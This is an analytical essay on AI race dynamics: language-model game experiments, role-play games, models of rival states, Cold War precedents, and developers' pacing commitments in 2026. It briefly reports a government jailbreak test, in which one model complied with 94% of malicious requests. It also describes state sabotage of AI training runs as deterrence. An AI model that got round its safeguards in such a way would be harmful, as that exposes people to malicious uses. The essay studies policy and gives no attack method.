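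The models may not have understood the game either. The researchers ran their main test of understanding on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a model that loses track of who is ahead can still give a valid answer in every round, so the resulting race will look normal.

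### Races with three to five companies

Han and colleagues predict that unsafe play is harder to stop when more developers compete. In their model, the risk needed to make safe play spread rises from 78% with two developers to 94% with five, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the others. The language-model experiments also included races with three, four and five developers, using two of OpenAI's small models.

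| Share of choices that were Unsafe | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies joined. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe far more often in these races than against a single rival, but that may not support the theory, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the prompt longer, and the researchers didn't run a two-company version that matched in other respects. They also ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies. These results can't show whether a leader in a crowded field should expect less matching.

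Position affected one of the two models' choices. GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position. When the prompt described a bold executive, GPT-5 nano's pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and companies in last place 50%. The researchers suggest that reckless companies were more likely to be in front because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, and that being ahead didn't make the model reckless.

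### Role-playing games with companies and states

People had been acting out the AI race for years before these experiments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, they divide their research effort between projects and take a few other actions, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. Most sessions had eight to twelve players, and at least 39 of the 43 included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Four sessions were for groups from AI companies.

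The facilitators report that the technology companies generally raced. They told governments how much they cared about safety, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Companies usually slowed down only under pressure from governments, through nationalisation or a partnership. Even when players agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, and then continues in secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a long detection lag makes this kind of cheating attractive. When players left negotiations until the end of the game, they often broke the deal within minutes, sometimes with cyberattacks or military force.

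Stealing rivals' models and research was one of the most common events in the games. A follower that steals the leader's work can catch up during a slowdown without speeding up its own research, a possibility the two-player experiment doesn't include. The facilitators also saw companies race almost every time all research was public. In Gan's model, full openness slows companies down because nobody can get ahead, but the teams in the games evidently still thought they could get ahead.

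Unlike the experiments, the game includes a disaster that harms everyone. Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to determine whether its system is safe, and a single failure causes the disaster. Players still raced and broke agreements. The best endings came when they recognised the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and signed agreements with strict verification. Even then, the outcome usually depended on a dice roll.

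Gruetzemacher and colleagues based these lessons on what three facilitators remembered, and don't present them as measurements. The facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game, refereed it and helped write the paper. They designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, which makes how often companies raced in the games weak evidence about real companies.

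The secret breaches are stronger evidence because players chose them freely, but real companies may cheat less often than the players did. A player who breaks an agreement in the last few minutes faces no consequences after the game ends, whereas a company would have to deal with the same rivals, regulators and customers the following year. Most of the facilitators' evidence about slowing also concerns agreements, so it is more useful for predicting whether a follower would keep a promise to match a slowdown than how it would respond to a leader that slowed alone.

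## Rival states: strategic analysis and past cases of one-sided restraint

In the role-playing games, technology companies usually slowed only when a government made them. A government can also be the trailing developer, or back one. Governments have more to fear from falling behind than companies do, and more ways to respond when a leading foreign developer slows down.

### What changes when the follower is a state

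A company that falls behind loses customers, but a government may expect to lose its independence, so its enmity can be close to 1. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be, so a state can hate its rival and still have low enmity. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Some of his colleagues feared that the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton thought it better to live under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. He wanted to beat Germany as much as anyone did, but he feared the disaster far more, so his enmity, as a ratio, was tiny.

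States can also steal a leader's models and research, as teams in the role-playing games often did. Theft alone can't put the follower ahead. But spies may also discover a slowdown that the leader never announced, so a hostile state could detect it sooner than a rival company would.

Rival states can use sabotage to set the leader back, a response companies don't normally have. The leader's government could also sabotage a follower that used the pause to race ahead.

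### When each state prefers a moratorium

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to pause or race. The table shows how the outcome changes with the lead and with the *winner's advantage*, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Disaster costs are multiples of the value of a safe victory, and luck has the smaller of the model's two weights.

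| Leader's lead | Winner's advantage | Both race if a disaster costs less than | In between | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.6 | Both pause or both race | 8.9 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | Both pause or both race | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | Leader pauses, follower races | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Leader pauses, follower races | 1.3 |

When the states are level, the middle range is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. When one state has a lead of 0.2, the leader would still pause if the follower did, but the follower stands in the way of a joint pause. Halving the winner's advantage makes a joint pause much easier to achieve in both cases.

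The further behind a follower is, the harder it is to persuade to match a pause. If the winner takes everything, a level rival will match a pause once a disaster would be 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. That threshold rises to 2.8 for a rival 0.1 behind and 3.6 for one 0.2 behind. Racing against a paused leader raises the follower's chance of winning by similar amounts, 26 points from 0.2 behind and 32 points from level. But the follower 0.2 behind wins only 38% of these races, against 82% for the level one, so its own haste causes a disaster less than half as often. In the patent-race models, distant followers gave up because effort cost them money. In this model, the only downside of racing is reduced safety. A government that regards AI as vital to its survival probably fits this model better, at least while it can afford the chips.

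As in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, luck makes the follower more cautious. Under the larger of the two weights for luck, a follower 0.2 behind matches the leader's restraint once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, down from 3.6 times. Roussel and colleagues interpret this weight as doubt about whether anyone can build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If so, any visible progress towards it reduces that doubt and makes a moratorium harder to reach, unless the progress also makes the danger look worse.

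Roussel and colleagues think the danger does look worse. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, American opinion polls, the declaration by 28 countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the safety institutes several governments then set up. This is weak evidence about the thresholds in the table, because most of it is Western and the decisive estimate is the one held by the follower's leaders. American policy has also since moved the other way, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states estimate the cost equally, and they leave differing beliefs and each state's party politics to later work.

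### Trust or sabotage

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, arguing that the assumptions used to justify racing should lead both states to prefer mutual restraint. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival would see a project to build it as an existential threat, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and even a successful project would put enormous power in the hands of the few people running it.

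In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. A state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same. This threshold was 80% in the assurance game with a 50% chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman chose their payoffs to show the shape of the game, so the 11% threshold is only as reliable as the assumed payoff of 10.

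In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese success as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. A Chinese slowdown would change that decision only if it reduced China's chance of success to below 10%.

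Their case against a secret dash for superintelligence is that rivals would either steal the work and keep pace or, if they couldn't steal it, might attack before it was finished. Rivals might hold off if they thought they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave the leader time for safety. They also argue that agreements could hold because the project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so confirming a pause would take inspectors or some check on the chips themselves.

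Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect rivals to follow a state that voluntarily halts AI development, because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states instead. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance would sabotage it, beginning with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, then moving to open cyberattacks on data centres, and then to missile strikes. They call this stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* and think it already exists.

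If states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, a slowdown is safer for the leader than the race models suggest. It reassures rivals that the leader isn't rushing for dominance, so they have less reason to attack. The leader also doesn't need a long lead, since it could disable a follower that overtook it and continued advancing. The threat of sabotage would also help each side demand inspections.

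This deterrence requires each state to be able to see and attack the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security must therefore keep out terrorists but not rival governments. A leader that protected its models against theft during a pause would weaken the deterrent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a government risking war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research, and they aren't sure that cyberattacks alone would work. But they allow that political leaders might take that risk, as Kennedy did over missiles in Cuba, if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

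### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic called for pacing in September 2026, four months after it had argued for a longer American lead. Its paper *2028* (2026) says that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and preventing those companies from training on the outputs of American models. One study cited in the paper estimates that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

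The essay's safety argument is that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper precautions and make both governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this, because in it a close follower forces the leader to cut its precautions. Anthropic also expects China to negotiate more seriously with a country that is well ahead. The company reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of evading safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

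A lead makes a slowdown possible, but someone still has to decide to use it that way. In the essay's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and the extra time is used to set rules and norms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of a lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the government would want to.

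The proposed lead might also give America less time than it seems to. Gan's follower was six months behind but needed twelve months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because it had learned so much from the leader. A follower twelve months behind that relied on its own research would also need about twelve. If the controls cut off copying but left China with strong independent developers, doubling the lead might not extend how long America could stop before China caught up. It would add more time if the controls also left those developers short of chips.

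Anthropic describes China's leaders as highly motivated to lead in AI, but it would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to check its premises. Rendall and colleagues accept that China competes but see little sign that it is racing towards superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the rhetoric of the nuclear arms race, and suspect that American companies have exaggerated the threat. But they think China might start racing if it became convinced that America was, and a policy openly designed to keep China two years behind could help convince it.

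### Four cases of one-sided restraint

Past cases of one-sided restraint by states involve weapons rather than AI. Four Cold War cases can't show how often such restraint works, but historians have a fair idea of what the other side knew and believed in each one.

The Soviet Union announced a halt to nuclear testing on 31 March 1958, days after finishing a large series. The United States, which had the bigger arsenal, knew this and was about to start its own series. It carried out more than 70 tests that year before stopping at the end of October, when talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then and tested twice more in early November. After that, both countries and Britain stopped testing for almost three years.

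During the halt, American officials could detect explosions in the air but not small ones underground, and they argued about whether Moscow was cheating. The main danger turned out to be hidden preparation. On 1 September 1961, with a day or two's notice, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. President Kennedy said that it had been preparing in secret for months. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but took nearly eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. This is a variant of the detection lag in the pacing model, because either side could gain an advantage by preparing to test without breaking the halt. An AI developer could likewise keep a training run ready to start throughout a pause.

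The American renunciation of biological weapons went much worse. President Nixon announced it on 25 November 1969, ordered the destruction of the stockpile and limited research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. He gave up less than it seemed, because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but from about 1973 it built a huge new programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat.

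Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying and had hidden their own programme. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by using double agents to suggest that secret work was continuing. The Soviet programme's growth also had other causes. The programme was decades old and its scientists wanted to catch up in genetics, so it might well have grown even if Nixon had done nothing. Western governments suspected the programme but had no insider's account of it until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

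That case supports Hendrycks and colleagues' suspicion of voluntary restraint. It also fits the signalling argument that a stop persuades nobody if the leader gives up little by stopping. Laboratories are easier to hide than data centres, so a secret Soviet-style programme would be harder to run in AI, unless better methods greatly reduce the computing power required.

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985 and repeatedly extended the halt. This time the rival could see the halt clearly, because seismic stations would have picked up any sizeable explosion, and in 1986 Soviet authorities let American scientists set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration still conducted more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. It said that the Soviet Union had stopped only after finishing a busy series of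 tests, and that America needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Better verification could not have changed the second reason. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other did, but the Reagan administration preferred to test whatever Moscow did. The halt had some effect on American politics. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though Congress later dropped the measure.

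One-sided restraint had its best result in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Neither side asked for a treaty or inspections.

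Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before the speech, so the offer didn't come as a surprise. More importantly, both men feared what could happen to the thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across Soviet republics that might soon be separate countries. A coup against Gorbachev had failed the month before, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Gorbachev therefore had his own reasons to withdraw the weapons, which had also lost much of their purpose when the Soviet army began to leave Eastern Europe. Moscow had moved them to Russia by May 1992, although American officials later complained that Russia hadn't kept all its promises.

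Fear of a shared danger therefore led to restraint in 1991, when a good example had failed to do so in 1985. The United States ignored the 1985 halt, even though it was easier to check than the 1991 cuts. Gorbachev could not check everything in 1991, but that mattered less because he would have wanted most of the cuts even if Bush had been bluffing. An AI leader in the same position would do better to convince a rival government that the danger exists in the rival's own laboratories too than to prove that its own halt is sincere.

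Rendall and colleagues suggest that one way to start could be to share AI safety research. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident. Stafford and colleagues describe the risk that a close and hostile follower would use shared safety research to race more confidently.

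### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By late November 2026, neither government had agreed to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan from September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi Jinping told him that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi's reported remarks did not address the pace of development, and Chinese developers kept releasing models throughout the autumn.

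In September, however, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations.

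Washington is meanwhile trying to lengthen its lead over China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a measure close to one Anthropic had requested in May. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably suspect that any American proposal for a joint slowdown was, like the chip restrictions, meant to keep China behind.

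The warning channel may be the most useful part of the dialogue. If an American company stopped work because its system had done something dangerous, Washington could tell Beijing within days what had happened, and Chinese developers could test their own systems for the same fault. Each government would still choose what to report, and the channel would not cover a secret acceleration, since that is not an incident. The channel could help a rival learn why a leader had slowed, but it would not assure the leader that the rival had slowed too.

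## What developers have said they would do if a rival slows or does not

Leading AI companies have said more than governments about how much a rival's conduct would affect their own. Some of their commitments are *unconditional* and hold whatever rivals do. Others are *conditional* and take effect, or lapse, depending on what rivals do. Many public statements are only *endorsements*, which support an idea without obliging the speaker to do anything. Conditional commitments matter most to a leader thinking of slowing down, because a follower's promise to slow when the leader does gives the leader a reason to go first.

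### Clauses written before the slowdowns

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases the safeguards a model needs on how dangerous it is. The company revised the framework in 2025 and may now adjust those safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. OpenAI said it would make any such change cautiously and in public. Critics said the company was already lowering its standards to release models faster, which OpenAI denied.

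This clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival makes a careless release, but doesn't oblige it to do anything if a rival slows down. A rival's behavior during training doesn't trigger the clause. The clause might deter carelessness, since a company that skipped safeguards to gain an edge could expect OpenAI to do the same. But if several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards.

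Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The rewritten policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). The company also promised to match its rivals' safety efforts.

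Making a pause depend on the lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the lead determines how far a developer can slow before a rival passes it. But in a close race, where the danger in that model is greatest, no company would have the lead it needs to pause. A company that had fallen behind wouldn't pause either, so the policy gives Anthropic no reason to match another leader's slowdown. Kaplan's claim holds in some models but not others. In Gan's simulation, a leader that stops alone for a year greatly reduces the risk if the danger ends once the first country finishes, but hardly reduces it otherwise.

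In June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. The leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, describes it as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because one of its rivals will always refuse. Full participation does become less likely as more companies are required to join. If four rivals were each 80% likely to join, independently of one another, the chance of all four joining would be only 41%.

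### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each system safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

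His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed "unilaterally" only to the first step, in which the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. The second step needs an antitrust exemption from the American government so that competitors can lawfully discuss their pace. The third might include a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei compares this to the SALT treaties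 on nuclear missiles and thinks it barely achievable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that Anthropic agreed to let others watch it, but that slowing down always depended on someone else.

Rivals answered within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added of evaluators that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He endorsed pacing, but his unconditional promise was about inspection, not a slower pace. In a longer statement that month, Altman backed shared standards and outside auditors but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

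Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, endorsed Dario Amodei's essay, writing "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would delay releases without slowing research. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists Google and Musk's company among those accepting evaluators, but it quotes pledges only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

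Even the unconditional promise to admit inspectors proved hard to keep in full. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published its findings in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A company can therefore admit inspectors as promised and still decide much of what its rivals learn from them.

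### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown a few days after Amodei's essay. He argued that each company has the responsibility and the incentive to slow its own work when safety requires it, because users won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. As an example, he cited Meta's Muse model, which the company had delayed "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking any rival to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also supported independent evaluators, and said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products rather than to "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

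Meta's position is that its pace depends on its own judgement, not anyone else's. A leader that slowed could expect Meta to carry on with its plans, but not necessarily to race.

Zuckerberg's incentives are real, but they work best for harms that customers notice or victims can sue over, and less well for a disaster too large for any company to compensate for. They also don't remove the reward for arriving first, which accounts for most of the pressure to hurry in Gan's simulation of three equal companies. The Muse delay shows that a company will sometimes give up months of sales without a pact. It is weaker evidence about training, because Meta could have kept improving the model while it held back the release.

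### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The Accord's terms don't depend on what rivals do, and none of them limits speed. That helps explain how Zuckerberg's company and Amodei's could both sign it, and how Trump could sponsor it. Trump had dismissed fears of AI going rogue as overblown, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Amodei later said that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his first step. However, an auditor may see much less than an evaluator with employee-like access.

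### Limits measured by perplexity

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a number on which rivals could base a common limit. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model works through a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave those tokens a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

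Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they try to minimise in *pretraining*, the stage when a model learns from an enormous body of text. OpenAI published its scores on a set of its own internal code. The middle columns below show those scores converted on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
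|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Over 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

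The gains look small, but Pachocki argues that major new abilities appeared along the way and that nobody could have predicted which score would bring which ability. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that none will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. This resembles the safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But the business news site PYMNTS points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

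He acknowledges four weaknesses. Companies train and test on different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, including the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, since no model can predict text perfectly. As scores approach that minimum, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could allow large gains in ability.

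The third weakness, and the most serious for pacing, is that the score can barely change while capability rises. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, although OpenAI's systems improved enormously in between. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might not have held back the reasoning models. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could also choose test data on which its model did badly, so outside evaluators would have to check the test as well as the score.

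Microsoft replied first. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, supported the initiative and reported a score of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores could be compared directly because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data and split text into tokens the same way. For other companies, Suleyman suggested a measure per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split. Researchers at Google DeepMind cautioned that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

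Anthropic had not published a score when Mowshowitz wrote about the proposal. It had just listed its shares, and he thought the legal quiet period, which ran until 14 December, might prevent it from publishing one. Altman tied the proposal to the Accord, whose signatories had agreed to establish safety standards.

So far, a rival has matched OpenAI's openness, but none has accepted a limit. Pachocki concedes that the scores also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, that could make a close follower less careful if a small advantage is likely to decide the race.

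### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised on 30 November

Amodei's second essay proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic also took two immediate steps that don't depend on rivals. It will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones, and it delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't satisfactory by then, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

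The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The difference roughly shows how much Anthropic will slow down alone and how much slowing it wants others to share. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down brings a competitive disadvantage.

Outsiders can't easily check either step. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The best evidence that the delay happened is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the company's risks and also stated that the call to pace the frontier "does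 not describe our own model development or release timelines".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons. Authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology would bring great benefits, and he believes that it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and the other two reasons suggest that he might not. Amodei does promise that Anthropic would stop, whatever its rivals did, if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Anthropic alone would make that judgement.

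He also expects rivals to copy good practices without any agreement. When a new recruit says that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice, and that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. But a company gives up more progress by copying a delay than by copying an inspection scheme.

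OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants every developer to follow the same standards, so that the more careful ones don't lose ground to the rest. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to say the same. It gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

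| Who and when | What they said they would do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Perhaps relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Conditional, and only a permission |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause only with a significant lead, and match rivals' safety efforts | Conditional |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Slow or pause if the other leading companies do so and can prove it | Conditional |
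| Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Admit embedded evaluators | Unconditional |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Support pacing | Endorsement |
| Meta, September 2026 | Slow when its own safety work requires it | Unconditional, but Meta decides when |
| Six companies, September 2026 | Adopt the Accord's controls and audits | Unconditional, but unenforceable |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Observe common limits once developers agree on them | Conditional |
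| Microsoft, November 2026 | Publish pretraining scores | Unconditional |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Wait 14 days before using new models to build others, and delay pretraining | Unconditional |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Never build superintelligence if that means losing control | Unconditional, but with no threshold |

Most of the unconditional promises concern openness or internal controls, and only Anthropic's November steps set a definite delay. The promises that could slow the industry more apply only if several companies act together. None of these companies has promised to slow if a single leader does.

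### The objection from smaller developers

Companies behind the leaders see a joint slowdown as a way to keep them behind. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says that in a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a private slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few companies with the most computing power and money. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* also quotes Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, who fears that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the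 race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down.

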